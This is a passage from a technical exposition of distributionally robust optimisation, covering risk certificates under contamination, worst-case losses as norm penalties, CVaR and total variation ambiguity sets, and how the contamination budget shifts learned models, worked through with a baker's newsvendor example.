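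### What the certificate covers

S limits the contaminant in the training objective, but it has no power over the real one. Some ordinary cases will fall outside S, and so may some of the contaminant. The designer also has to work with an estimate of P, called the centre, which could be a fitted statistical model. Chen and colleagues prove a risk certificate that accounts for all of this. For a loss that is never negative, with probability at least 1−δ,

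E_Q loss(θ, z) ≤ (1−ε_eff)A_S(θ) + ε_eff M(θ) + L_p(θ) × τ^(1−1/p)

for every θ at once.

A_S(θ) is the average loss under the part of the centre inside S, and M(θ) is the largest loss in S. The weight ε_eff, or effective tolerance, combines two sources of error. One is the centre mismatch ε_c, which is the linear-vacuous distortion between the centre and P inside S. The other is the share of test cases inside S that come from the contaminant, ε*R(S)/Q(S). If this share is c, then

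ε_eff = ε_c + c − ε_c c.

The last term of the certificate covers cases outside S. Their total probability is at most τ = (1−ε*)γ + ε*(1−R(S)), where the first part comes from ordinary cases and the second from the contaminant. L_p(θ) measures the typical size of the loss under Q, with emphasis on large losses. It is the p-th root of the mean p-th power of the loss, for some p above 1, which is the root mean square when p = 2.

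For example, suppose ε_c = 0.05, ε* = 0.1, P(S) = 0.95 and 80 per cent of the contaminant falls inside S. Then Q(S) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935, and the contaminant makes up 0.08/0.935, or 8.6 per cent, of the test cases in S. The effective tolerance is 0.05 + 0.086 − 0.004, or about 0.131. The mass outside S is at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065. With p = 2, the outside term is √0.065, or about 0.25, times the root mean square of the loss.

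The budget needed inside S is therefore larger than the true contamination level, because it also has to cover errors in the centre. Where the contaminant falls changes both parts of the bound:

| Share of contaminant inside S | Effective tolerance | Mass outside S, at most | Multiplier on the root mean square loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.145 | 0.38 |
| 80 per cent | 0.131 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
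| All | 0.149 | 0.045 | 0.21 |

The outside term can easily be the largest, even when the whole contaminant lies inside S. When the baker makes 110 loaves, the average loss is 52 and the worst loss in S is 720, and in the 80 per cent case the first two terms add up to about 140. Suppose that on one morning in a hundred, customers want 800 loaves, which is far outside S and gives a loss of 5,520. Those mornings alone bring the root mean square loss to at least 552 and the outside term to about 141. They add only 55 to the expected loss, so the bound is loose.

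Raising p lowers the multiplier, which falls to 0.13 at p = 4 in the 80 per cent case, but L_p grows with p and may become infinite. In their newsvendor experiment, Chen and colleagues draw ordinary demand from a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails are so heavy that L_p is infinite for any p of 3 or more.

The designer cannot evaluate the certificate before deployment, since ε*, R(S) and L_p(θ) all depend on the unknown test distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore present it as a breakdown of the sources of risk when no test data are available. Training ignores the outside term and minimises only a version of the first two, with the chosen ε in place of ε_eff. If the baker trains this way, a plan's better performance at a demand of 800 does not improve its training objective.

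The most familiar estimate of P, the training sample, causes a further difficulty. If demand is continuous, P gives each exact value zero probability, while a sample of n cases gives each observed value at least 1/n. The observed values lose all their probability in going from the sample to P, so ε_c is 1 and the certificate does not apply. Chen and colleagues therefore use P as the centre and the sample only to approximate the average loss under P, which replaces the mismatch with ordinary sampling error. If P is estimated with a fitted model instead, the mismatch can vanish as data accumulate, but their conditions for this include the model having the right form.

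### Worst losses in closed form

Restricting the contaminant to S makes M(θ) finite for continuous losses, but the designer still has to calculate it for every θ considered in training. Many common losses have a formula for M(θ).

Suppose the loss is linear in the case, a·z + c, where a and c depend on θ. Let μ be the centre of S. On an ellipsoid, every case can be written as z = μ + Σ^½u, where Σ is the covariance matrix that the fitting part supplied and u is a vector no longer than t. The loss is then a·μ + c plus the product of u and Σ^½a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at most t times the length of Σ^½a, and it reaches that value when u points in the same direction. The worst loss is therefore

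M(θ) = a·μ + c + tN(a),

where N(a) is the length of Σ^½a, which is also the standard deviation of a·z when z has covariance Σ.

The same formula holds on a box, with a different N. If each variable i can deviate from its centre by up to tvᵢ, the opponent moves it to whichever end of its range raises the loss, so N(a) is the sum of vᵢ|aᵢ| over all variables.

A piecewise-linear loss is the largest of several linear ones, and its worst value is the largest of their worst values. For the absolute loss |a·z + c|, the worst value is |a·μ + c| + tN(a). The baker's loss has two pieces because he loses 8 for each loaf short and 3 for each loaf left over. In a town where demand ranges from 0 to 200 loaves, the centre is 100 and the greatest deviation from it is 100. If he bakes 110 loaves, the shortage piece is −80 at the centre and can rise by 800, to 720, while the surplus piece is 30 and can rise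 by 300, to 330. The worst loss is the larger of the two, 720, as before.

When a and c depend linearly on θ, a box leads to a linear programme and an ellipsoid to a second-order cone programme, both of which standard software solves efficiently. But the number of pieces can become a problem as goods are added. The newsvendor loss has 2⁵ = 32 pieces with five goods, because each can be short or in surplus, and more than a million with 20. On a box, one can avoid this by finding the worst-case loss for each good separately and adding these losses.

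That convenience comes from letting every variable take its worst value at once. Suppose two bakeries share a fixed group of customers, so one gains almost exactly what the other loses. A box around their two demands includes days when both surge, but an ellipsoid fitted to the pair is thin and excludes them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend ellipsoids by default, and boxes only when the designer wants to guard against variables moving independently.

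### The worst loss as a norm penalty

For linear regression with absolute loss, let S combine an ellipsoid of features, centred on μ, with an interval of outcomes that extends a distance h on either side of m_Y. Chen and colleagues show that the worst loss is

M(θ) = |m_Y − w·μ − b| + h + tN(w).

The first term is the prediction error at the centre of S, and h is the same for every model. The remaining term, tN(w), grows with the feature weights, since N is a norm, a measure of a vector's size. Minimising the worst-case risk therefore means minimising the average loss plus a norm penalty on w with weight εt and a smaller adjustment for the error at the centre.

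This is close to regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting. Ridge regression, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights. The ellipsoid penalty differs from ridge regression's in that it is not squared and scales each weight by how much its feature varies. The box penalty adds up the absolute weights, as the lasso does.

Because the penalty depends on the product of ε and t, a budget of 0.1 with t = 3 penalises the weights as much as a budget of 0.05 with t = 6. The strength of a budget therefore depends on the choice of S. It also depends on the number of features. If the features are independent and normally distributed, an ellipsoid that contains 95 per cent of the data has t = 2.0 for one feature, 4.3 for ten and 11.2 for a hundred. At ε = 0.1, going from one feature to a hundred raises the penalty εtN(w) from 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations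 of the model's predictions, although γ and ε stay the same.

Logistic loss has a similar formula. It increases with −y(w·x + b), so if the opponent may choose either label, its largest value on an ellipsoid of features is

M(θ) = log(1 + exp(|w·μ + b| + tN(w))).

When the exponent is large, this is nearly equal to |w·μ + b| + tN(w), so it too acts as a norm penalty. As S expands to cover the whole space, t goes to infinity and any non-zero w makes the penalty infinite, which explains the constant classifier.

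### Gradient training and the smooth maximum

Neural networks have no such formula, because their loss is a complicated function of the input. Designers usually train them by gradient descent on minibatches, which are small random samples of the training data. Each step computes how the loss on one minibatch changes with θ and adjusts θ to reduce it. The largest loss in the minibatch is a poor quantity to minimize this way, because its gradient depends on only one case and can change abruptly when a different case has the largest loss.

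For their text classifier, Chen and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth maximum,

T log[(1/n) × sum of exp(lossᵢ/T)],

taken over the n cases in a minibatch, with T = 0.1. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) studies the same function in detail, with 1/T as its parameter. As T grows, it approaches the average loss, and as T shrinks to zero, it approaches the largest. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of all the cases, with weights proportional to exp(lossᵢ/T). At T = 0.1, a case whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight.

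*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a training algorithm that computes this loss on each minibatch and takes roughly as much time and memory as ordinary minibatch training. However, the approximation underestimates the worst loss in several ways.

Because the smooth maximum takes an average inside the logarithm, it can fall below the true maximum by up to T log n, which is 0.42 for T = 0.1 and a batch of 64. This hardly matters if one case has a loss of 5 and the rest have 0.1, where the smooth maximum is 4.58. But if that case has a loss of only 0.5, the smooth maximum is 0.16, close to the average of 0.11. A smaller T reduces this error. When Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with T = 0.01, the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy kept the same general shape.

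A smaller T cannot help with cases that are missing from the batch. If a type of case makes up one in 1,000 of the training data, it appears in a batch of 64 with probability 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6 per cent. In the other 94 per cent of steps, the smooth maximum responds to the worst case present. Suppose these rare cases have a loss of 5 and all others 0.1. With T = 0.1, the smooth maximum is 4.31 over the whole dataset, but averages about 0.38 over batches of 64. A batch would need nearly 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one rare case.

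Correcting this is difficult because the rare cases would need enormous influence when they appear. In the same example, the exact gradient gives each of them about 1,000 times its weight in an ordinary average, so a single step could change the model drastically. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* assumes a limit on these weighted gradients in its convergence proofs and acknowledges that this assumption can be restrictive.

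The smooth maximum also changes which contaminant the model is protected against. In the text experiment, Chen and colleagues approximate S by removing training comments with high scores and drawing batches from the rest. The contaminant can then contain only real comments with their existing labels, whereas M(θ) over the full bulk set would also include unseen inputs and wrong labels. This avoids guarding against word counts that no real comment could produce, but the certificate for S does not apply to a maximum taken over batches.

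## Adding, removing and moving probability mass

In the forward contamination set, the opponent adds cases to the training distribution. Researchers also use ε for two other ambiguity sets, one in which the opponent deletes cases and one in which the opponent moves probability from some cases to others. The same value of ε protects against different changes in each set.

### Three sets with one symbol

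The density ratio dQ/dP measures how common a case is under the test distribution Q relative to the training distribution P. If customers want 80 loaves on 20 per cent of mornings under P and on 10 per cent under Q, the ratio for that demand is 0.5.

In the forward set, where Q = (1−ε)P + εR, the density ratio is at least 1−ε for every case. It has no upper limit, because R can put all its mass on one rare case, or on cases that never occur under P.

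The reverse contamination set swaps P and Q. It contains every Q for which P = (1−ε)Q + εR, so the opponent forms Q by deleting a share ε of P and rescaling the rest. The density ratio is now at most 1/(1−ε) and can fall to zero. Any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q.

The total variation ball contains every Q whose total variation distance from P is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. The opponent may move up to a share ε of the mass from any cases to any others.

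For the baker, a budget of 0.1 gives these ranges:

| Ambiguity set, ε = 0.1 | Mornings with a demand of 80 | Mornings with a surge to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None (training distribution) | 20% | 0% |
| Forward | 18% to 28% | 0% to 10% |
| Reverse | 11.1% to 22.2% | 0% |
| Total variation | 10% to 30% | 0% to 10% |

The sets also need different budgets to cover the same change. When demand rose from 80 to 120 on one morning in twenty, the forward set needed a budget of 0.25 to include the new distribution, the reverse set needed 0.20, and the total variation ball needed 0.05.

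### The same model under each set

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90 per cent of training cases and a loss of 1 on the other 10 per cent. The largest possible loss is 5, on a kind of case that the training distribution does not contain. At ε = 0.1, the worst distributions are:

| Ambiguity set | Cases with loss 0.1 | Cases with loss 1 | Cases with loss 5 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
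| None (training distribution) | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.19 |
| Forward | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.671 |
| Reverse | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Total variation | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.68 |

Deleting a tenth of the cases barely raises the expected loss, because there are so many easy cases that most of them remain. Adding a tenth raises the loss to more than three times its original value. The total variation opponent removes only easy cases, while the forward opponent has to make moderately hard cases rarer too. This explains the small difference between 0.671 and 0.68.

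### Deleting the easy cases

The reverse opponent's best strategy is to delete the share ε of cases with the lowest losses. The worst-case risk is then the average loss over the worst 1−ε of cases under P, which is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), written here as CVaR[worst 1−ε].

A designer can compute it without sorting the cases, by minimising

η + E_P max(loss − η, 0)/(1−ε)

over a single number η. To see why, take any η and any Q in the reverse set. The expected loss under Q is at most η plus the average amount by which losses exceed η under Q. That average is at most 1/(1−ε) times the corresponding average under P, because no case becomes more common by a larger factor. If η is the loss at which the opponent stops deleting, both steps become equalities for the worst Q. In the example η is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.09/0.9 = 0.20.

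Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that minimising over θ and η together is a single convex problem when the loss is convex. The reverse set also needs no bulk set. If losses are never negative, its worst-case risk is at most A(θ)/(1−ε), which is finite for every ε below 1 as long as the average loss is finite. This bound holds only because the opponent cannot introduce new cases.

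### Moving mass

The worst-case risk over the total variation ball is

(1−ε) × CVaR[worst 1−ε] + εM(θ).

The formula has the same form as the forward risk, except that the CVaR replaces the average loss A(θ). Kuhn and colleagues prove it by duality, and Chen and colleagues prove it by building it from the other two sets.

Take any Q in the ball and let α be its distance from P, so that α ≤ ε. Each case has one probability under P and another under Q, and the smaller of the two is the part they share. The shared parts add up to 1−α. Rescaled, they form a distribution C, and the remainders of P and Q form distributions R₁ and R₂:

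P = (1−α)C + αR₁

Q = (1−α)C + αR₂.

The first equation places C in the reverse set around P. The second makes Q a forward contamination of C. The opponent therefore turns P into Q by deleting R₁ and adding R₂.

The expected loss under Q is (1−α) times the expected loss under C, plus α times the expected loss under R₂. The loss under R₂ is at most M(θ). The loss under C is at most CVaR[worst 1−ε], because the opponent can reach any distribution with the larger allowance ε that they can reach by deleting a share α. Since M(θ) is at least as large as the CVaR, raising α to ε cannot lower the resulting bound, so the expected loss under Q cannot exceed the formula.

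The opponent can also get as close to that bound as they like by deleting the share ε of P with the lowest loss and putting the same share on cases whose loss is at or near M(θ). This changes the probability of any event by at most ε, so the new distribution is still in the ball. In the example, R₁ consists entirely of cases with loss 0.1 and R₂ of cases with loss 5.

Writing B(θ) for the average loss over the easiest share ε of cases, one can rearrange the formula as

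A(θ) + ε(M(θ) − B(θ)).

The 2025 paper *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives a version of this for small budgets and finitely many outcomes, where the opponent moves mass from the outcome with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. In the example, the risk is 0.19 + 0.1 × (5 − 0.1) = 0.68, as before. The forward risk has A(θ) in place of B(θ), so the total variation risk is higher by ε(A(θ) − B(θ)). If losses are never negative, this difference is at most εA(θ).

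The two sets therefore often favour similar models. For the baker, B(θ) is zero for both 110 and 120 loaves, since each is exactly right on a fifth of ordinary mornings. The total variation risks are 52 + 720ε and 60 + 640ε, so the ten extra loaves become worth baking at a budget of 1/10, compared with 1/11 under forward contamination. Both sets also need a limit on the worst-case loss. The total variation ball contains every forward contamination with the same ε, so its risk is infinite whenever the forward set's risk is.

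### Reading ε and CVaR in the literature

Averaging over the worst 10 per cent of cases requires a reverse budget of 0.9. A reverse budget of 0.1 averages over the worst 90 per cent, which is why it raised the expected loss in the example only from 0.19 to 0.20. A budget of 0.9 raises it to 1.

Papers also index the CVaR differently. Kuhn and colleagues use the fraction averaged, so their 0.9-CVaR covers the worst 90 per cent. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) uses the fraction left out, so its CVaR at 0.9 covers the worst 10 per cent.

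A single paper can use both conventions. Chen and colleagues attach the subscript 1−ε to the CVaR of the reverse set, where it means the worst 1−ε of cases. They use the same subscript for a rival CVaR method in their house-price experiment, where it means the worst ε. In that experiment they tried ε from 0.025 to 0.2 for both methods, which for the CVaR method corresponds to reverse budgets from 0.975 down to 0.8.

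Papers also differ in two ways on how they define total variation. First, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses an ε that is twice the mass moved, so its 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 in the example. Second, Jin and colleagues treat total variation as one of a family of divergences that they define as infinite whenever Q contains cases that P does not. Under that definition, the opponent in the example can move mass only to cases with a loss of 1, and the worst-case risk falls from 0.68 to 0.28.

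### Groups hidden in the training data

The reverse set suits a designer who worries that a model with a low average loss works badly for some group of people. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognition, which is less accurate for people with minority accents. If speakers with a certain accent supply 10 per cent of the training data, P is a mixture of 10 per cent those speakers and 90 per cent everyone else, so a test population of only those speakers belongs to the reverse set at ε = 0.9.

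The same reasoning applies to every group that makes up at least a tenth of P, including groups that nobody has identified. This matters when the designer cannot record group membership. Duchi and colleagues note that lenders in the United States may not generally ask applicants about their race. Their method requires only a lower bound on the size of the groups it should protect, which corresponds to 1−ε. They assume this bound is below one half, so the reverse budget ε is above one half.

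A forward budget of 0.1 protects these speakers much less. It covers test populations in which their share is between 9 and 19 per cent, but not one in which they are the only users, because that would require removing everyone else. It does cover a test population in which up to a tenth of users have an accent absent from the training data, whereas no reverse budget below 1 covers a population with any such users.

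The reverse set can also be too pessimistic, because the opponent may select cases by their outcomes. Suppose the labels are partly random, so that a model gets 10 per cent of cases wrong whatever their features. The worst 10 per cent of cases are then the mistakes, so the CVaR of the 0–1 loss at that level is 100 per cent, even though no group defined by features has an error rate above 10 per cent.

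Duchi and colleagues therefore let the opponent select only by features. They average the loss over the possible labels for each set of features and then take the CVaR of those averages, which is 10 per cent in this example. A real dataset seldom contains several labels for identical features, so they cannot compute the averages directly. Instead, they assume that the average loss varies smoothly with the features and minimise an upper bound that they can estimate. Their theoretical guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows, although they report low worst-case losses even with many features.

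Selecting by features alone can also be too optimistic. The researchers give the example of using the type of crime to predict whether someone will reoffend. Income and location may affect the outcome and differ between racial groups, so people with the same recorded features may have different risks. The basic method assumes that the relationship between features and labels is the same in every group, and the researchers add an extension for cases where it is not.

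### Why divergence balls stay on the training data

The reverse set is a limiting case of f-divergence ambiguity sets. An f-divergence ball limits the average penalty on the density ratio's departures from 1, whereas the reverse set caps the ratio itself. Duchi and Namkoong study a family in which the penalty on a large ratio grows like its k-th power. A higher k makes it harder for the opponent to concentrate probability mass on a few cases, and as k goes to infinity the penalty becomes the hard cap that gives the CVaR.

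With a lower k, the opponent can make a few cases very common, so the designer needs more data to estimate the resulting risk. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error shrinks with the sample size n like n^(−1/2) when k is at least 2, but only like n^(−1/3) when k is 1.5. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data in the second case, rather than four times as much.

Like the reverse set, these balls are restricted to events that are possible under P. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common choice, is the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio. If a designer centres the ball on a sample and Q gives any probability to a case outside it, the density ratio there is infinite. The divergence is then infinite too, so a ball of any finite radius excludes Q.

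A KL ball also stops growing once its radius reaches log n, if the sample contains each of its n cases once. The opponent's most extreme option is to put all the probability on one case, which raises that case's probability from 1/n to 1 and gives a divergence of log n. At that radius the ball contains every distribution over the sample, so the worst-case risk is the largest loss in the sample, and increasing the radius further doesn't change it.

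Chen and colleagues observed this in their newsvendor experiment. One KL method used batches of 50 simulated demands, for which the limit is log 50, or about 3.91. Its results at radii of 5 and 10 were identical. Another KL method used 2,500 demands, which raises the limit to 7.82, but it became very costly at large radii because a few extreme demands dominated its estimate of the risk.

A ball centred on a fitted model instead of a sample can include new cases, provided that the model gives them some probability. But Jin and colleagues show that a cap on the density ratio still excludes any Q with a heavier right tail than P, because the ratio eventually exceeds any cap. They add that heavy-tailed losses are often the real danger in financial risk management. A KL ball can admit heavier tails, but Duchi and Namkoong note that its worst-case risk is finite only if the average of an exponential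 function of the loss is finite. That average is infinite when demand is as heavy-tailed as in the newsvendor experiment.

The forward set includes distributions with heavier tails at any positive budget, because the opponent can choose an R with any tail. Confining R to a bulk set makes the objective finite but excludes these heavier-tailed distributions.

### Separate budgets and small movements

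The total variation ball uses the same ε to limit how much probability mass the opponent can remove and how much it can add. Protecting every subgroup that makes up a tenth of the training population requires letting the opponent delete 90 per cent of P, but a total variation budget of 0.9 also lets it fill 90 per cent of the test data with the worst possible cases. In the example, the risk would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6.

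Chen and colleagues suggest a set with separate budgets for deletion and addition as future work. If the opponent could delete 90 per cent of P but add only 1 per cent of new cases, the risk would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04. Fontem and Ji (2026) study another extension, called generalised total variation ambiguity sets. According to Chen and colleagues, Fontem and Ji keep the worst case finite by assuming that all possible cases lie in a bounded region.

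None of these sets handles a small change that affects every case. If customers buy one extra loaf every day, the forward set, the reverse set and the total variation ball all need ε = 1 to include the new distribution. A Wasserstein ball with a small radius can include it, though Duchi and Namkoong caution that Wasserstein balls lead to tractable problems only under restrictive conditions.

Lévy–Prokhorov sets combine both kinds of change. The opponent may move every case by up to a small distance and also move a share ε of the mass anywhere. Bennouna, Van Parys and Lucas use sets of this type in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, and Chen and colleagues note that the worst-case risk again combines a CVaR with a largest loss. When the distance is zero, the set is the total variation ball. For a baker who makes 110 loaves, with a budget ε of 0.1, the total variation risk is 124. Also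 allowing every day's demand to shift by one loaf raises it to 128.2.

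## How the budget changes the learned model

As the contamination budget ε rises, the objective (1−ε)A(θ) + εM(θ) puts less weight on the average loss A(θ) and more on the worst loss M(θ), so a different model may minimize it. The model learned with a larger budget never has a lower average loss or a higher worst loss than the one learned with a smaller budget.

### Why the trade goes only one way

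Dividing the objective by 1−ε does not change which θ is best, and it gives

A(θ) + rM(θ), where r = ε/(1−ε).

The ratio r is the largest rise in average loss the designer will accept to lower the worst loss by 1. It is 1/9 at ε = 0.1 and 1 at ε = 0.5. The baker's ten extra loaves raise the average loss by 1/10 for each unit they cut from the worst loss, so they become worth baking at ε = 1/11, where r = 1/10.

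Now take two budgets with ratios r₁ < r₂, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the best models for them. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own ratio:

A(θ₁) + r₁M(θ₁) ≤ A(θ₂) + r₁M(θ₂)

A(θ₂) + r₂M(θ₂) ≤ A(θ₁) + r₂M(θ₁).

When one adds these inequalities, the average losses cancel and leave

(r₂ − r₁)(M(θ₂) − M(θ₁)) ≤ 0.

Since r₂ is larger than r₁, M(θ₂) cannot exceed M(θ₁). The first inequality then implies that A(θ₁) cannot exceed A(θ₂).

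This argument works for any loss and any class of models, but it assumes that training finds the best θ. Neural network training usually finds only an approximate solution, so A and M may sometimes move the wrong way between two similar budgets.

The baker's plan changes in jumps:

| Budget | Loaves | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/11 | 110 | 52 | 720 |
| 1/11 to 3/11 | 120 | 60 | 640 |
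| 3/11 to 3/5 | 145 | 135 | 440 |
| 3/5 to 1 | 146 | 138 | 438 |

Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.25 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.3 more than doubles the average loss.

### The lowest achievable risk

Let V(ε) be the lowest worst-case risk any model achieves at budget ε. Each model's worst-case risk is linear in ε, so V is the minimum of a set of straight lines. It is therefore concave, meaning its slope never increases as ε grows.

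Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, prove the same result for any objective that mixes the average loss over a sample with the worst-case risk over an ambiguity set. They point out that the lowest achievable risk therefore rises fastest at small budgets. For the baker, V rises from 52 at ε = 0 to 438 at ε = 1, and half of that increase occurs by ε = 0.36.

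A larger budget always gives a larger ambiguity set exactly when the permitted contaminants include the training distribution P and every mixture of P with another permitted contaminant. This condition holds if the contaminant may be any distribution on a bulk set that contains all of P. It fails if the baker assumes that customers want exactly 110 loaves on every unusual morning. Raising the budget then lowers the worst-case risk of baking 110 loaves, and if the budget exceeds the true level ε*, the ambiguity set no longer contains the true test distribution.

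Tsang and Shehadeh warn that averaging the solutions at ε = 0 and ε = 1, to avoid solving the problem for values in between, works well only near those two ends. They add that the average may not be a valid decision when the choices are whole numbers. At ε = 0.4, a weighted average of the two solutions, 110 and 146 loaves, gives about 124 loaves and a worst-case risk of 286, while baking 145 loaves lowers the risk to 257.

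V provably changes gradually with the budget. The best decision also changes gradually if the objective rises steeply enough away from its minimum. Near ε = 1/11, the baker's objective is almost flat between 110 and 120 loaves, so a tiny change in the budget can change the best decision by ten loaves.

### Compromises that no budget selects

Suppose a designer has three models to choose from:

| Model | Average loss | Worst loss |
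|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 100 |
| Y | 14 | 80 |
| Z | 20 | 40 |

Minimizing worst-case risk does not select Y at any budget ε, even though Y is a reasonable compromise that neither X nor Z beats on both measures. X has the lowest worst-case risk when ε is below 1/7, and Z has the lowest when ε is above 1/7. At ε = 1/7, X and Z both have a risk of 22.9, and Y has 23.4.

Minimising a weighted sum of the two losses can select only models on the lower edge of the convex hull of the available loss pairs. Y lies above the line from X to Z, so no weighting selects it. A designer who can tolerate an average loss of up to 15 would do better to minimise M(θ) subject to that limit, which gives Y.

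If the loss is convex in θ and the designer may choose any θ in a convex set, A and M are both convex. Every efficient compromise then minimises some weighted sum of A and M, although several may share the same ε, as the plans between 110 and 120 loaves do at ε = 1/11. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because their losses are not convex in their parameters.

### Estimating a location

A smoother example makes it possible to calculate the effect of every budget exactly. Suppose a designer wants a single number θ that is close to future measurements. The measurements always lie between −10 and 10, and under P they have mean 1 and variance 1. The loss is the squared error (z − θ)², so

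A(θ) = 1 + (θ − 1)².

The largest loss occurs at the end of the range farther from θ, so M(θ) = (10 + |θ|)². ERM chooses θ = 1, which has an average loss of 1 and a worst-case loss of 121, at −10.

For θ between 0 and 1, the derivative of the worst-case risk is

2(1−ε)(θ − 1) + 2ε(10 + θ) = 2(θ − 1 + 11ε).

This is zero at θ = 1 − 11ε. The best estimate moves from 1 towards 0 as the budget rises, and reaches 0 at ε = 1/11, where both ends of the range are equally far from it. A lower θ would make 10 the worst measurement and raise both A and M, so θ stays at 0 for all larger budgets.

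| Budget | Best θ | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 121.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.01 | 118.6 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.30 | 109.2 | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 1/11 | 0 | 2.00 | 100.0 | 10.91 | 11.91 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 2.00 | 100.0 | 21.60 | 25.00 |

For budgets ε up to 1/11, the average loss rises by 121ε² and the worst loss falls by 242ε − 121ε². Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the increase in average loss 25 times as large, but the reduction in worst loss only about five times as large. The average loss rises slowly at first because ERM minimizes A, and the curve is flat at its minimum. The worst loss is not flat there, so it begins to fall immediately.

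*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) reports a similar pattern for the variance of rewards on new data. For a small robustness parameter δ, robust optimisation changes the variance in proportion to δ but the mean reward only in proportion to δ². This pattern depends on a smooth average loss. The baker's average loss has corners, so budgets below 1/11 do not change the solution or its average loss.

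A small budget reduces average performance only slightly, but its overall benefit can also be small, because the lower worst loss matters only in the share ε of cases that come from the contaminant. At ε = 0.05, the worst loss falls by 11.8, but the worst-case risk falls only from 7.00 to 6.70. Most of that risk is unavoidable, because no estimate has a worst loss below 100.

### Budgets that are too small or too large

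Suppose the designer trains with a budget ε, but the true contamination level is ε*. The worst-case regret is the chosen model's worst-case risk at ε* minus V(ε*), the lowest achievable worst-case risk at that level. As a function of the contamination level, the model's worst-case risk is a straight line that touches the curve V at ε, and the regret is the gap between the line and the curve at ε*.

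In the location example, if both levels are at most 1/11, the regret is

(11(ε − ε*))².

A budget that is too high by a given amount has the same regret as one that is too low by that amount. If ε* is 0.05, budgets of 0.02 and 0.08 both have a regret of 0.11, while ERM has a regret of 0.30.

This symmetry ends at 1/11. A larger budget leaves θ at 0, so the regret from overestimating contamination never exceeds 1, even if the designer sets ε = 1 and no contamination occurs. Underestimating it can lead to greater regret. ERM's regret is 3.4 when ε* is 0.2 and would reach 21 if every case came from the contaminant.

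For the baker, by contrast, a large budget can be worse than none. At ε = 0.5, the baker makes 145 loaves, and if demand never surges, the average loss is 135, compared with 52 for the ERM plan of 110 loaves. Even if demand surges to 200 on a fifth of mornings, the expected loss is 196, compared with 185.6 for the ERM plan and 176 for the best plan, 120 loaves.

A large budget can move the baker's plan further than it can move the estimate. The estimate that minimises the worst-case loss is only one unit from the training mean, but the plan that minimises the baker's worst-case loss produces more bread than customers want on an ordinary day.

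### The right budget and the wrong contaminant

Even a correct ε does not guarantee that the robust model will do better than ERM. Suppose ε and ε* are both 0.05, but every contaminated measurement is 10 instead of −10. The robust estimate, 0.45, has an expected loss of

0.95 × 1.30 + 0.05 × 9.55² = 5.80.

ERM's estimate of 1 has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9² = 5.00. The best estimate for this contaminant is 1.45, with a loss of 4.80, so the robust method moved θ in the wrong direction.

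The guarantee still holds, because 5.80 is below the worst-case risk of 6.70. But it only bounds the highest loss that any contaminant can cause, and does not ensure that the robust model has lower loss than ERM under the contaminant that actually occurs.

Under squared loss, the estimate closer to the mean of the test distribution has the lower expected loss. With a correct budget of up to 1/11, the robust estimate does better than ERM only if the contaminated measurements average less than −4.5. If they are spread evenly between −10 and 10, ERM does better. At ε = 0.05, its expected loss is then about 0.25 lower than the robust estimate's. When every contaminated measurement is −10, the robust estimate's expected loss is lower by a similar amount, about 0.30.

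The set of permitted cases determines the direction of the adjustment. If the designer had assumed a range from −8 to 12, the worst measurement would have been 12, and the best estimate at a small budget would have been 1 + 11ε. At ε = 0.05, this estimate is 1.55, and its expected loss is 4.81 when the contaminated measurements are all 10. Moving the assumed range by two units thus reverses the effect of the budget, even though P and ε stay the same.

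### Expected cost against worst-case sensitivity

Other ambiguity sets lead to a similar trade, but with a different second quantity. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which a decision's worst-case risk rises when the ambiguity set starts to grow from P alone. For a small set, the worst-case risk is approximately

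A(θ) + g(ε) × sensitivity,

where g(ε) is usually ε itself, but is √ε for smooth f-divergences such as the KL divergence. By solving the DRO problem for a range of set sizes, a designer therefore finds decisions that come close to the best available combinations of expected cost and sensitivity.

For forward contamination, the sensitivity is M(θ) − A(θ), the slope of the worst-case risk with respect to the budget. Gotoh and colleagues note that the formula is then exact at every budget, not just small ones. Increasing the budget never increases the learned model's sensitivity, because it never raises M or lowers A.

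Their formulas for other sets differ on which of the baker's plans is more robust. In the table, the opponents in the forward, total variation and Wasserstein sets can use demands of up to 200, while those in the reverse and f-divergence sets can only reweight ordinary mornings. For total variation, ε is the share of probability moved.

| Ambiguity set | Worst-case sensitivity | 110 loaves | 120 loaves |
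|---|---|---|---|
| Forward contamination | Worst loss minus average loss | 668 | 580 |
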